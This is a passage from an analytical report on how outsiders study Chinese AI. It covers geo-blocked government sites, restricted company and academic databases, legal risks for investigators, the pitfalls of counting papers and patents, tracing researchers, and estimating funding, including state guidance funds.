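Brussee raises his estimate to about 10%, because some sites that timed out would have refused the visitor anyway. That is probably a little low, because he appears to apply the 5.6% rate of server refusals to the sites that timed out. That rate is a share of all sites, including those his requests never reached. Nearly 10% of the sites his requests did reach refused them, and using that rate gives a total of about 12%. Both figures are rough, since blocking and time-outs both cluster in particular places.

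The earlier MERICS test found that only 3% of government sites were geo-blocked, but it covered the most visited sites and Brussee tested all of them, so the two figures don't measure a trend. Some blocks are temporary. The national legislature's site blocked most foreign visitors for three days in May 2024, and Jiangxi province blocked its provincial sites in early 2025 and later reopened them. A blocked page is therefore worth trying again a few months later.

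The cheapest improvement for an analyst is a connection in Hong Kong. About a third of the sites that block the rest of the world are open to Hong Kong, and far fewer requests from there time out. A mainland connection would be better but is hard to get. China's campaign against unlicensed virtual private networks (VPNs), which route a user's traffic through another location, has left most established providers without servers in the country. Some services help Chinese people abroad watch films from China, but their security is doubtful. MERICS warns that China's counter-espionage law appears to target people who find creative ways around access limits.

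### The commercial databases

Analysts usually use Chinese commercial databases instead of searching thousands of separate websites, but those databases closed to foreigners in quick succession. The financial data company Wind began withholding some information from offshore users in September 2022, according to Zhu and Xie's May 2023 Reuters report, *China's top financial data provider restricts offshore access due to new rules*. The withheld information included companies' shareholding structures and ultimate controllers, which analysts need to trace ownership. A Wind salesperson told a customer that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, had instructed the company to do this. The company databases Qichacha and Tianyancha also shut out offshore users for months.

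CNKI, the main Chinese academic database, restricted access from abroad on 1 April 2023. *The Joint Statement on CNKI Suspension* (2023), from the Society for Chinese Studies Librarians, lists dissertations, conference proceedings and patents among the content that users abroad could no longer download. Ithaka S+R's *Reflecting on Restricted Access to a Chinese Research Lifeline* notes that CNKI's largest collection, its journal articles, stayed open, though some reports at the time made the suspension sound like a complete shutdown.

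Some of this access has since come back. California Digital Library's *Access Restored to CNKI Resources* (2024) says that the University of California regained its suspended databases in March and April 2024, though some journal articles were still unavailable and did not appear in searches while CNKI checked their copyright. Qichacha passed a CAC security review and announced an overseas version, starting with business customers in Singapore and Hong Kong. Shen's *Chinese corporate data provider Qichacha to launch overseas platform after Beijing approval* reports that the company promised to offer the same types of data as in the domestic version.

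How open Chinese company records appear in 2026 depends on where the user is. Han Kun's *Offshore Company Shareholder and Director Disclosure Regimes* (2026), a commentary by a Chinese law firm, says that the public can generally look up shareholders, directors and changes of ownership through the official registry, Qichacha or Tianyancha. That is a fair description for users in mainland China, but overseas users face restrictions. Bellingcat's *China-related resources* describes one commercial database that shows them a company's name and identity code, but requires an account with a Chinese mobile number to see shareholders. Such numbers are tied to the holder's identity card, so a foreigner can't easily get one. Aiqicha, another company database, shows visitors from outside the mainland a notice that it doesn't support access from their region.

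QCC says login, location and language barriers make the official registry impractical to use directly from overseas. QCC has an interest in making this claim because it sells an alternative, but Brussee's results make it believable.

The identity of a company's beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it, is still the hardest fact to get. China now makes companies report it, and older companies had until 1 November 2025 to comply. According to QCC, those filings go to regulators and not to the public. Foreign vendors therefore have to work out who the owner is from chains of shareholders.

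A restored service may also be incomplete. Users can't see what, if anything, the CAC's review removed from Qichacha's overseas version. One test would be to compare the shareholder histories it gives with records saved before 2022.

Access is also unlikely to be stable. Cory (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, describes the CAC as both a state regulator and an organ of the Communist Party, and says outsiders cannot reliably tell which role lies behind a decision. Since August 2026, companies that handle "important data", a vaguely defined category, have had to assess their data security every year. Regulators share the assessment reports with the state security authorities, according to National Law Review's *China Newsletter* (2026). If a data vendor handles such data, its foreign service will face repeated review.

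### Why harmless records worry Beijing

Chinese authorities rarely explain individual restrictions, and Brussee found no public policy document that mentions geo-blocking. But their general worry that harmless records can reveal secrets when combined is well documented. A 2018 analysis on the website of the state secrets agency argued that big data blurs the line between confidential and non-confidential information, and it discussed foreign open-source intelligence at length. In 2022 the State Council told officials to prevent leaks caused by "data aggregation" when they publish government information. Anhui began its consistent blocking about six months later, though Brussee calls the connection circumstantial.

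The officials have a point about the technique. Datenna's sample profile of the Shenzhen company works this way, since none of the records behind its "critical" rating need to be secret.

The argument could justify hiding nearly everything, because nobody can know in advance which record will complete the picture. But the government needs to publish, because businesses have to know the rules and Beijing uses disclosure to catch corrupt local officials. That conflict probably explains why the restrictions are uneven. The United States has also restricted access, blocking visitors from mainland China and Hong Kong from some of its government and military websites.

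### Legal risk and reprisals

In March 2023 Chinese authorities raided the office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for its clients, and detained five local employees. In April police questioned staff at the Shanghai office of the consultancy Bain. In May state television publicised raids on Capvision, which arranges paid conversations between its clients and industry experts, and accused it of helping foreigners obtain state secrets.

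At the end of April, lawmakers had also widened the counter-espionage law. According to Zhu and Xie, it now bans the transfer of any information related to national security and defines spying more broadly. The change took effect in July, after all three incidents, so the authorities had acted without it. Mintz was fined about $1.5 million for carrying out surveys for foreign clients without approval, an offence under much older rules. The five employees were free by March 2025, two years after the raid.

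China's new rules on supply-chain security took effect on 7 April 2026. Article 13 covers anyone who breaks Chinese law while investigating supply chains in China. CMS's *China Releases Key Regulations to Safeguard Industrial and Supply Chain Security* says the article creates no new prohibition and only ties such work to existing security law. White & Case's *China issues new supply chain security regulations* expects enforcement to focus on work that the authorities see as harming national interests, and to spare ordinary commercial checks. Morgan Lewis' *China Enacts First Comprehensive Regulations on Industrial and Supply Chain Security* (2026), however, says the rules may discourage extensive due diligence altogether.

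Lawyers at Sidley suggest that the purpose of an inquiry may matter, and contrast a neutral request about one transaction with a China-focused investigation whose main aim is to comply with a foreign restriction. An American exporter who asks a Chinese server company where its Nvidia chips ended up is doing something close to the second. Penalties under the rules can include limits on sending data abroad and, for individuals, a ban on leaving China, according to WITA, a trade association in Washington.

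China can also penalise firms that have no office there. It sanctioned MERICS in March 2021 and Kharon in December 2023. CTILS's *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security* describes a US data intelligence firm, which it doesn't name, that China punished in 2023 for allegedly collecting sensitive information about Xinjiang and supporting US sanctions. In October 2025 the Commerce Ministry put TechInsights on its "unreliable entity list", which bars people and organisations in China from dealing with it, and specifically from sending it data. TechInsights can still buy a Huawei phone in a third country, so its bigger loss is probably the people in China who might have talked to it.

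Since the start of 2026, an amended Cybersecurity Law has also let the authorities freeze the assets of foreign entities that endanger China's cybersecurity, according to Mondaq's *Checking In, Checking Out*. It isn't clear whether copying a government website in bulk could count as endangering it.

### Access to people

Usually only people who work at a laboratory can answer questions such as why it dropped a project. They are becoming harder to reach too. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly out of concern that they might disclose confidential information. Soon afterwards The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees could no longer travel abroad freely. Researchers who stay home still publish papers, so the main loss is informal conversation at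 conferences, which is also the hardest to measure.

Vague laws have a similar effect even when no one issues an order. Stefan Messingschlager, a historian at Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg, argues in *Hinter dem Einwegspiegel* ("Behind the One-Way Mirror") that uncertainty alone influences behaviour, because universities, companies and interviewees have to guess which information might later count as sensitive. In *Conditional Access and Epistemic Resilience in European China Studies* (2026), he adds that access limits shift the risk onto local contacts and junior scholars. Some questions aren't worth asking because an analyst in Washington or The Hague usually risks a refused visa, while the engineer they call risks prison.

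### Black box or curated access?

In China Observers' *When the Evidence Base on China Becomes a Policy Risk*, Messingschlager calls the present situation "curated access". China still publishes a great deal, but some of it is late, blocked, expensive or legally uncertain, and analysts have fewer independent sources to check against each other. Foreign commentators often say that China is becoming a "black box" again, but he thinks this comparison is misleading. In the 1950s and 1960s outsiders relied on official statements, refugees' accounts, radio broadcasts and the Hong Kong press, whereas today they have far more material than anyone can read.

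He is mostly right about company records. CNKI's databases came back and Qichacha built an overseas version, which is inconsistent with calling China a black box. The courts are an even better example. The Supreme People's Court opened a public library of selected cases while it cut back the mass publication of rulings. The library held 5,040 cases by July 2025.

Much of the loss of access is unintentional, which the word "curated" obscures. In Brussee's figures, time-outs affect about four times as many government websites as deliberate blocking does, and website updates broke four times as many links as deliberate deletion did. An analyst who assumes that every gap hides something will mistake technical faults for secrecy. "Black box", however, is close to accurate for the capability of unreleased AI models.

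Messingschlager's most useful proposal is an "access-and-constraint statement", in which researchers say what they could not get. In a company profile it might read: "We took shareholder data from QCC on 3 March. The provincial tender site refused connections from the Netherlands and Hong Kong. We searched court rulings only from 2021 onward." Without such a statement, the reader can't tell whether "no military contracts found" means that the analyst looked and found nothing or couldn't look at all.

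### What archiving can repair

Archiving works well against deletion if someone saved the page in time. Scholars of China have long downloaded anything useful as soon as they see it, according to Ithaka S+R. A good copy includes the attachments, the web address and the date. It should also have a hash, a short code computed from the file, which changes if the file does. An analyst can then show that the copy is unchanged and compare it with a version that later reappears with sections missing.

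Archiving helps much less against geo-blocking, because most public archives also connect from abroad. Brussee dated Anhui's blocking from the Wayback Machine's records, which suggests the archive has been recording refused requests instead of Anhui's pages since October 2022. Someone in China could make the copies, but they would then bear the legal risk.

A new archive also can't easily recover older material. The foreign ministry's database of press briefings returns only the latest 1,000 results for any search, and PKULaw, Peking University's database of laws and policies, takes extensive measures against bulk copying. Archives have gaps of their own, since people save what seems important or controversial at the time. They are less likely to have saved a dull tender notice from 2019 that later turns out to matter.

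Messingschlager wants libraries, universities and ministries to build shared collections that clearly record when a source changed or vanished, so that analysts depend less on private archives and commercial brokers. Smaller countries would benefit most, because they can't afford several subscriptions and a team that reads Chinese. Until such collections exist, vendors like Datenna and Sayari probably hold some of the best old copies of Chinese registry data. Their customers can at least ask when the vendor last copied each record from its source, because a shareholder list from 2021 can look as current on a dashboard as one from last week.

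## Reading research papers and patents

China's restrictions have limited outside access to research papers less than access to registries and court rulings. Chinese AI researchers publish most of their ambitious work in English, in international journals, at conferences or as preprints, so the blocked academic databases matter mainly for dissertations and applied work in Chinese. Patent offices have to publish the patents they grant. Papers and patents are numerous and list names, dates and addresses, which makes them easy to count. Many headlines about China overtaking the United States in AI are based on these counts.

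### Making a count

The choice of database affects the results. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey, uses OpenAlex, a free catalogue that includes preprints. ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker, which covers 74 technologies, uses Web of Science, a commercial database of established journals and conference proceedings. The tracker leaves out preprints, which made up roughly a quarter of the AI items in Stanford's 2024 count (about 62,500).

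Neither count covers much research published in Chinese. Stanford counts only English-language papers. ASPI (2023) found that 98.7% of the papers in its first edition were in English. It calls this a limitation but expects researchers to send their most important work to the big international journals. That expectation is probably right for AI.

Analysts also have to decide which papers count as AI. Stanford uses software that compares titles and abstracts with a list of 15,000 computer-science topics. It found about 258,000 AI papers for 2024, or 41% of all computer-science publications. That category is broad enough to include both a hospital's image classifier and research on large language models. ASPI writes search terms for each technology by hand, and in the first edition each search returned between 871 and 526,738 papers. It keeps the terms secret so that nobody can manipulate the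 rankings, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether the searches find the right papers.

The last step is to credit each paper to one or more countries. Suppose a paper has five authors. Four work at universities in Beijing, and the fifth works at an American university but also lists a laboratory in Shanghai. Stanford gives every country on the paper one full credit, so China and the United States get one each. ASPI's *Methodology* gives each author 20% and splits the fifth author's share between the two employers, so China gets 90% and the United States 10%. Stanford's rule favours countries that often collaborate with others. Neither rule depends on nationality, so a paper by a Chinese citizen at Google counts as American research.

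Some papers have no usable address. Stanford couldn't assign a country to 39.3% of the 2024 total, a sudden jump that it attributes to changes in the catalogue's data. It credits China with 17.8% and the United States with 7.3%. Excluding the unplaced papers raises these shares to about 29% and 12%, but those estimates assume that the unplaced papers are distributed across countries in the same proportions as the rest, and nobody knows whether they are.

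The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives China's share of publications as 23.2%, which seems to come from the previous year's edition of the index. A reader who compared it with the current edition's figure would conclude that China had lost nearly a quarter of its share in a year, when the likelier explanation is that address data is missing from OpenAlex.

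### China's rank depends on the count

Papers at leading conferences are a narrower measure, because reviewers reject most submissions. MacroPolo, a Chicago think tank, traced researchers with papers at NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, in 2019 and 2022. The figures are now old, but they show the share working in China rising from 11% to 28% and the share working in the United States falling from 59% to 42%.

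The table below compares them with Stanford's counts and with ASPI's shares of highly cited papers, as reported in *Could've seen it coming* on The Strategist, ASPI's own commentary site. The last row comes from Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, which also tracks the notable models each country releases.

| What is counted | Period | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI papers (Stanford HAI) | 2024 | 17.8% | 7.3% |
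| Citations of AI papers (Stanford HAI) | 2024 | 20.6% | 12.6% |
| Most-cited 10% of machine-learning papers (The Strategist) | 2019–2023 | 36.5% | 15.4% |
| Most-cited 10% of language-processing papers (The Strategist) | 2019–2023 | 24.1% | 24.8% |
| Researchers with NeurIPS papers, by workplace (MacroPolo) | 2022 | 28% | 42% |
| The 100 most-cited AI papers (Stanford HAI) | 2024 | 41 | 46 |
| Notable AI models (Stanford HAI) | 2025 | 35 | 59 |

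China leads by a wide margin on measures that depend on volume, and the United States leads on more selective ones. India also published slightly more AI papers than the United States in 2024, but few people conclude that Indian AI is ahead.

China is also doing better on the selective measures. In 2021 the 100 most-cited papers included 64 with American authors and 33 with Chinese ones. However, with only 100 papers on the list, a country's count can change sharply from year to year. Australia went from two papers to 14 in one year. The list for a recent year can also change as citations accumulate.

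Companies also accounted for six of the 100 most-cited papers in 2024, down from 19 in 2022. Over the same period they came to dominate model building, and in 2025 they produced more than 90% of notable models. The most-cited papers therefore increasingly describe the work of universities rather than that of the companies building the strongest models.

### The argument over ASPI's tracker

The tracker's 2026 update covers papers from 2021 to 2025. According to *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* in The Strategist, China published more high-impact papers than any other country in 69 of the 74 technologies, three more than in the previous edition. ASPI counts a paper as high-impact if it is among the most-cited 10% of its year. One of the three new leads is in natural language processing, the field behind chatbots, where the United States had been narrowly ahead.

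The update also rates the risk of a Chinese technology monopoly as "high" in 41 technologies, now including machine learning. That rating requires at least three times as many high-impact papers as the nearest rival and eight of the world's top ten institutions. Rivals can read published papers, so "monopoly" is a strong word for a lead in them.

Marina Yue Zhang, of the Australia-China Relations Institute in Sydney, criticised the tracker's first edition soon after it appeared. Zhang (2023) argues that a lead in research output doesn't amount to dominance in a technology, and estimates that Chinese industry takes up less than 4% of the research from the country's universities. She finds China's large output unsurprising given its enormous research workforce, and says that counting self-citations favours big organisations. She also argues that the tracker gives too little weight to the standing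 of journals and authors, which could hide the people doing groundbreaking work. On some other citation measures, she says, the United States is well ahead in many fields.

ASPI had addressed some of this in its original report, a few weeks earlier. It wrote that self-citations can be legitimate, but conceded that researchers tend to cite colleagues in their own country, which boosts countries that publish a lot. It checks its rankings against the H-index, which combines the number of papers with their citations, and treats a field as too close to call when the two disagree. This is a weak check, because the H-index relies on the same citations and shares the same bias. ASPI also hoped that the debate would not "get stuck on the relative merit of one analytical approach over another".

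A calculation shows roughly how much the bias could matter. Suppose country A publishes 75 papers and country B publishes 25, all equally good. Each paper cites ten others, and authors are three times as likely to cite any particular paper from their own country as any particular foreign one. A's authors then give nine of their ten citations to A's papers, and B's authors give five of their ten to A's. A's papers receive 800 citations, or about 10.7 each, while B's receive 200, or eight each.

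A's papers look a third better than B's, although they aren't. But A would have three times as many good papers even without any home preference. That preference probably exaggerates China's lead in fields like machine learning rather than creating it, and without it some of the 41 "high" ratings might fall to "medium". Zhang's criticism of the measure is therefore right, but it doesn't overturn the finding that China produces more highly cited research.

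Her point about technology is a stronger objection. ASPI defends its use of citations partly by showing that patents draw on the best papers. Patents cite 80% of the top 0.01% of papers, 60% of the top 0.1% and 40% of the top 1%. But the tracker uses the top 10%, where the rate is presumably lower still. ASPI says that using only the top 1% would leave too few papers in some fields.

Jet engines show how long the delay can be. China now produces about 75% of the high-impact research on advanced aircraft engines, according to *Research*, ASPI's page of answers for tracker users. A researcher quoted in e-mc2.gr's *China leads research in 90% of crucial technologies*, a repost of a *Nature* news story, uses the same engines to argue that papers don't necessarily bring engineering skill or commercial success. ASPI made a similar point in 2023, noting reports that Chinese engines were unreliable.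 ASPI now says, fairly, that the tracker measures research effort and not a country's current level.

### Patents

Patent figures differ even more, because "patent" can refer to an application, which is only a request, a grant, which means that an examiner accepted the application, or a patent family, which is all the filings, in any country, that protect the same invention. Counting families avoids counting one invention several times.

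In 2024 the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, counted patent families in generative AI, which produces text or images. It found about 38,000 from China and about 6,300 from the United States between 2014 and 2023. The second-largest filer in the world, after Tencent, was the insurance group Ping An. Ping An does serious work on AI, but few people would have ranked it second in the world at building models.

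Stanford HAI has newer figures, which instead cover patents granted in all areas of AI. Of the 131,121 granted worldwide in 2024, China had 74.2% and the United States 12.1%, again a ratio of about six to one. China's share was under 20% a decade ago.

Counting citations reverses the ranking, putting American patents ahead of Chinese ones. Analysts treat a citation from a later patent as a sign that the earlier invention was useful. American patents received 51.9% of citations to AI patents granted between 2010 and 2024, and Chinese patents received 29.8%. About 19% of American AI patents have no citations after ten years, compared with 44% of Chinese ones.

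Comparing patents by citations favors the United States somewhat. American law requires applicants to disclose the earlier inventions they know to be relevant, so American patents tend to have long reference lists. Applicants everywhere mostly cite patents from their own country, so those citations go mostly to other American patents. China's patents are also newer on average and have had less time to collect citations. Stanford itself notes that researchers dispute how well patent citations measure influence.

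Another common filter is to count only the patent families that include a filing abroad. Foreign patents cost money for translation, lawyers and fees, so a company that pays for them presumably thinks the invention is valuable. Most Chinese AI inventions are protected only in China, so this filter drastically reduces China's total. But the filter is flawed, because a company barred from the American market by sanctions has less reason to patent there, however good its invention is.

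China's domestic patent total is high partly because local governments subsidised filings for about two decades. Dang and Motohashi's *Patent statistics: A good indicator for innovation in China?* (2015) estimated that these programmes raised patent counts by more than 30%. In 2021 the patent office ordered local governments to stop subsidising applications that year and to phase out payments for granted patents by 2025.

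Other incentives to patent remain. Patents help a company qualify as a "high and new technology enterprise", a status that cuts its income tax rate from 25% to 15%. The five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 set a target of 12 "high-value" invention patents for every 10,000 people. The official definition of high value includes any invention patent in a strategic emerging industry, such as AI. The target was meant to discourage low-quality patents, but it also gives officials a reason to welcome patents labelled as AI.

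### What patents miss

Patent offices normally publish an application 18 months after its first filing, unless the applicant asks for earlier publication, and examination often takes longer. A patent granted in 2024 usually describes something the inventors had worked out by 2022 or 2023. Stanford's report on the 2024 grants came out in 2026. Chinese developers now release new models every few months.

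The delay may also partly explain why US patents rarely name Chinese language models. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) found that US patents and applications often named American models such as LLaMA, ChatGPT and Claude, but almost never Chinese ones such as Qwen and DeepSeek, even though researchers at American companies use Chinese models in their preprints. Jin and colleagues suggest that lawyers and compliance departments discourage companies from naming Chinese models in legal documents.

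That is plausible, but Qwen and DeepSeek became famous outside China much later than ChatGPT did. Many applications filed in the year after DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025 would have become public only from the second half of 2026, so the search would be worth repeating in 2028.

A more basic problem is that the companies with the best models have little reason to patent the methods that make them good. If a patent disclosed a recipe for mixing training data, a rival could copy it undetected, because the recipe doesn't show in the finished model. Keeping it secret is cheaper and safer. Patents suit inventions that a competitor has to use in the open, such as a phone feature or a chip design. Developers who publish their methods in papers can't patent them either, unless they file first or within the short grace period some countries allow.

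The remaining patents mostly cover applications of AI and work by large companies with patent departments. Stanford HAI describes a typical Chinese example, a 2022 patent on predicting how much computing power different services in a cluster will need. It would help an analyst establish that a company runs large clusters, but it contains almost no information about the models running on them.

### Following people

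Papers are better evidence about people. Each one lists its authors and where they work, so a series of papers by the same person gives a rough career history. But authors can be hard to tell apart, because thousands of Chinese researchers have names that become "Wei Wang" or "Li Zhang" in Latin letters. Company names cause the same problem, but a unified social credit code identifies each company, and researchers don't have one.

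Many researchers have an ORCID iD, a permanent number for scholars that works much like that code. ASPI takes the numbers from Web of Science and looks up each person's degrees and jobs in the ORCID database. It can then show where people who wrote highly cited papers took their first degree, where they did postgraduate work and where they are now. The method only covers researchers who registered, put the number on their papers and filled in their records. Engineers at companies and staff of military institutes probably have less reason to do this than university professors, so they are likely to be underrepresented.

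The samples can also be tiny. In its 2023 report, ASPI said that 68.6% of high-impact authors on aircraft engines had trained in China and still worked there. Another 21.6% had done postgraduate work in the "Five Eyes" countries: 9.8% in the United States, 7.8% in Britain and 3.9% in Canada. Each of these percentages matches a whole number of people out of 51 (35, 11, 5, 4 and 2), so the sample was probably 51 people, two of whom account for Canada's 3.9%. ASPI itself warns against reading too much into the movements of "a handful of researchers", but giving percentages to a decimal place makes the sample look larger than it is.

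Stanford's talent data come from Zeki, a company that tracks only people outside China. The data show that the average net flow of AI researchers into the United States fell from a peak of about 325 in 2022 to 26 in 2025, but not how many researchers went to Beijing instead.

Tracing researchers' careers works best with a small group of named authors, because an analyst can check each one by hand. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his core research team was "all local". Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution then traced the researchers named on the company's papers and found that more than half had never left China to study or work. This broadly supports Liang's claim but shows that it was oversimplified.

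Papers also show links between institutions. A joint paper by a start-up and a military university is as good evidence of a link as a joint patent. The Strategist's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* used shared authorship to show that US-Chinese research collaboration peaked in 2019, although the United States is still China's largest research partner.

Affiliations can be false, however. Alex Joske's *Picking flowers, making honey* (2018), also for ASPI, found scientists from the Chinese army publishing under civilian-sounding affiliations. Some from the army's Information Engineering University, for example, listed their employer as the "Zhengzhou Information Science and Technology Institute". An analyst who searched only for the university's real name would have missed their papers.

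### CSET's watchboard

CSET has tried to turn this kind of material into a warning system. In *China's Advanced AI Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) describe a database and a prototype "watchboard" they built to follow Chinese work towards general AI, by which they meant software that can cope with new situations on its own. They took the idea from military "indications and warning", in which analysts list the events that would precede an attack and then watch for them. For AI, the events might include a new laboratory, a change of research director or the announcement of a very large model.

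The data covered people, institutions and research, and the paper describes the work of some 30 organisations. Hannas and colleagues chose institutions by their standing, publications and stated aims, relying mostly on Chinese-language sources. They also published the lists of indicators and keywords behind the board. Because nobody knew which route would lead to general AI, they watched mainstream machine learning, research that imitates the structure of the brain, and devices that connect brains to computers.

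This was a sensible hedge in 2022, when a watchboard limited to language models would have looked narrow, but it also spread the analysts' attention over fields that have since mattered much less to Chinese AI.

The main difficulty was deciding how much weight to give each event. Hannas and colleagues admit that there were "no metrics to measure progress" towards general AI, so any score rests on an analyst's judgement. Their entry for Alibaba shows how easily that judgement can go wrong. In 2021 Alibaba's DAMO Academy announced a model with a trillion parameters and said it aimed to lead the world in general AI. Five months later it announced one with ten trillion. On size alone this would have been among the most alarming events on the board, but the Qwen models that later made Alibaba a serious competitor are far smaller.

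The board also depended on its list of institutions. DeepSeek was founded in 2023, so a list made in 2022 could not have included it, and its parent was a hedge fund that few analysts would have thought to watch. Hannas and colleagues had acknowledged that they might have missed something important "happening in a provincial lab or hiding in plain sight".

They hoped the project would become or inspire a general platform for monitoring foreign technology, which they said the United States lacked. The same group has since published more studies of Chinese AI, but these are ordinary reports, and it isn't clear whether the board continued after its pilot. CSET's best-known public tools now come from its Emerging Technology Observatory and count papers and patents by country, company and topic. They are useful for finding who works on what, but they don't issue warnings.

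### Did the papers predict the models?

In January 2025, days after DeepSeek's success had pushed down American technology shares, ASPI argued in The Strategist that its tracker had made the company's advance foreseeable. According to the tracker, China had overtaken the United States in highly cited machine-learning papers in 2017. Chinese institutions held the top five places in the field, and Tsinghua University, where several of DeepSeek's key researchers studied, was second.

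The facts are relevant, but the organisation that makes the tracker only made the argument after the event. An indicator that turned in 2017 is also a poor guide to when something would happen, since the landmark language models of the next several years, including GPT-3 and ChatGPT, came from American companies. The tracker had China ahead in 57 of 64 technologies at the time, so the same reasoning implied a shock in 57 fields, and The Strategist didn't count how many had produced one.

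The result also depends on the field chosen. In machine learning, China had more than twice the American share of highly cited papers, which would suggest that its models should have been well ahead. In language processing the two countries were almost level, which is closer to what happened. By 2025 it was clear which field fit better, but choosing it in 2023 would have been a guess.

Jin and colleagues offer better evidence that papers can reveal the direction of research. After the United States restricted chip exports in October 2022, Chinese research shifted towards methods that save computing power, such as compressing models, running them more efficiently and adapting them by retraining only a small part. DeepSeek's later models were known for this kind of efficiency. The study looks back from 2026 and can't prove that the restrictions caused the shift. A careful reader could have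 seen the shift in the papers of 2023 and 2024, but not that a Chinese laboratory was about to match a leading American model.

A fairer test would rank Chinese institutions by their 2021 paper and patent counts and compare that ranking with the models each had released by 2025. Nobody appears to have published such a test. The ranking would probably do well on Zhipu (now Z.ai), which grew out of a Tsinghua laboratory, but it would miss DeepSeek and Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, because both companies were founded in 2023.

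Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, was already well known to people who read AI papers when he started the company. In 2019 he was a lead author of XLNet, one of the most influential language models of its time, written with colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Google. An analyst following individual authors would have had good reason to look at Moonshot in its first week, but couldn't have predicted from those papers how good its Kimi models would be. As companies publish less, researchers' names are also likely to get harder to find.

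ASPI's tracker includes new papers too late to inform most decisions. ASPI will add papers from 2026 in June 2027, and because the tracker counts five years of papers at a time, a laboratory that stopped publishing at the end of 2026 could keep a high rank for years.

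## Following the money behind Chinese AI companies

A laboratory that stops publishing still has to pay its staff and its computing bills. Funding can therefore reveal a serious AI company earlier than patents do, and the names of its backers help to trace its links. Most of the funding figures quoted come from commercial databases of funding rounds, which cover American start-ups much better than Chinese ones.

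### How a funding round becomes a record

In a funding round, a company sells new shares to investors. Database firms learn of the deal from the company, its investors or newspapers, and record the date, the investors and the amount. Stanford HAI takes its figures from one such firm, Quid. HAI's total for private investment covers venture capital and private equity deals by AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013.

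Quid found 5,505 of these deals worldwide in 2025, 324 of them with no disclosed amount. The total evidently counts those 324 as zero, because the reported average of $66.5 million per deal matches the total only if they are excluded. This has little effect on the world total but probably affects China's more, because start-ups there often announce only that they have raised "several hundred million yuan".

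The Chinese company registry is a partial check, since new shareholders have to appear there. But it records a company's nominal capital, which can be a tiny fraction of what investors paid. The model developer Zhipu, whose legal name is Knowledge Atlas Technology, had paid-in capital of 40.3 million yuan, according to its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*. By then investors had put in more than 8.3 billion yuan, about 200 times as much.

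### Money that the databases miss

American AI companies raised $285.9 billion in private investment in 2025, about 23 times the $12.4 billion that Chinese ones raised. Stanford HAI warns that these figures leave out government-backed funding and so probably understate China's spending, and The Next Web (2026) repeated both the ratio and the warning. Government funds are only part of what the figures leave out.

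Large companies pay for most of their AI work out of their own revenue, so this spending doesn't appear in data on funding rounds. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) puts AI investment by Chinese technology companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance at tens of billions of dollars, probably more than all the Chinese rounds in Quid's data. The American figures have the same gap. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and similar companies spent about $420 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. Including in-house spending would raise both countries' totals, but it would raise the American total far more.

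An owner can also use its profits to fund a company without a funding round, as DeepSeek's hedge-fund parent did. Bank loans don't count as investment either.

Government help with computing is the hardest kind to price. MERICS's *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* describes local government vouchers that typically cover 20% to 50% of a start-up's computing costs. Shenzhen, the most generous city, caps its vouchers at a combined 500 million yuan a year. Enikos, a Greek news site retelling a New York Times article, reports that the municipal government gives companies in one technology park outside Beijing free computing worth tens of millions of dollars. These sums are small next to the billions described above, but a young company may value them as much as a funding round.

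The 23-to-1 ratio also depends heavily on the choice of year. Since 2013, American companies have raised $757.3 billion and Chinese ones $131.8 billion, a ratio of less than six to one. Without 2025 and 2024, which can be roughly estimated from Stanford's growth rates, the totals fall to about $362 billion and $110 billion, or just over three to one. American investment grew by 160% in 2025, when OpenAI's $40 billion round was more than three times what all Chinese companies raised that year.

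### Where the $184 billion comes from

Press reports often compare the American $285 billion with the more than $184 billion that state-guided funds reportedly put into Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Enikos reports the second figure, and Stanford HAI gives it as an estimate. It comes from *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, a 2024 paper by Beraja, Peng and two other economists.

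Researchers studied guidance funds, which Chinese government bodies set up to steer capital into industries they choose. They took a list of 1,863 such funds from two Chinese deal databases and looked up the funds' holdings in Tianyancha's copy of the company registry. About 73% of the money went into other funds first, so they followed it through up to four layers of funds until it reached a company that makes something. This accounted for more than 90% of the total money.

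A keyword search of companies' registered business descriptions matched about 1.4 million Chinese companies. Some of the keywords are specific to AI, such as "machine learning" and "facial recognition", but others are broader, such as "big data", "robotics" and "automation". Of the matching companies, 9,623 had received money from the funds, $184 billion in all.

This definition counts all the money invested in a maker of warehouse robots, or in any company that added "big data" to its description to sound modern. Much of the $184 billion probably went to companies that do not compete with OpenAI. MERICS finds that chipmakers get the most state support, while model developers get much less direct help. In other ways the figure is too low, because it leaves out loans, grants and free computing and stops in mid-2023, about half a year after ChatGPT appeared.

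The percentages don't quite fit either. Beraja and colleagues report that government funds provided $912 billion in total and that 23% of it went to AI companies, which would be $210 billion. The most likely explanation is that the percentage applies only to the money they could trace to a company.

Others have introduced errors when summarising the study. According to *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a brief from Stanford's SCCEI research centre, the 23% went to "1.4 million AI-related firms". But 1.4 million is the number of companies that matched the keywords, and fewer than one in a hundred of them received any of the money.

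### A guidance fund among the shareholders

For an analyst profiling one company, the study's findings about how government funds invest are more useful than its total. Only about a fifth of the funds' transactions with AI companies were direct. In the rest, the manager of another fund chose the company. A government fund three layers up the ownership chain is therefore weak evidence that any official picked the company or has heard of it.

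Private investors seem to draw the same distinction, since they were much more likely to follow a government fund that had invested directly than one that had invested through an intermediary. Of the 4,115 AI companies with both government and private investors, about 71% received government money first.

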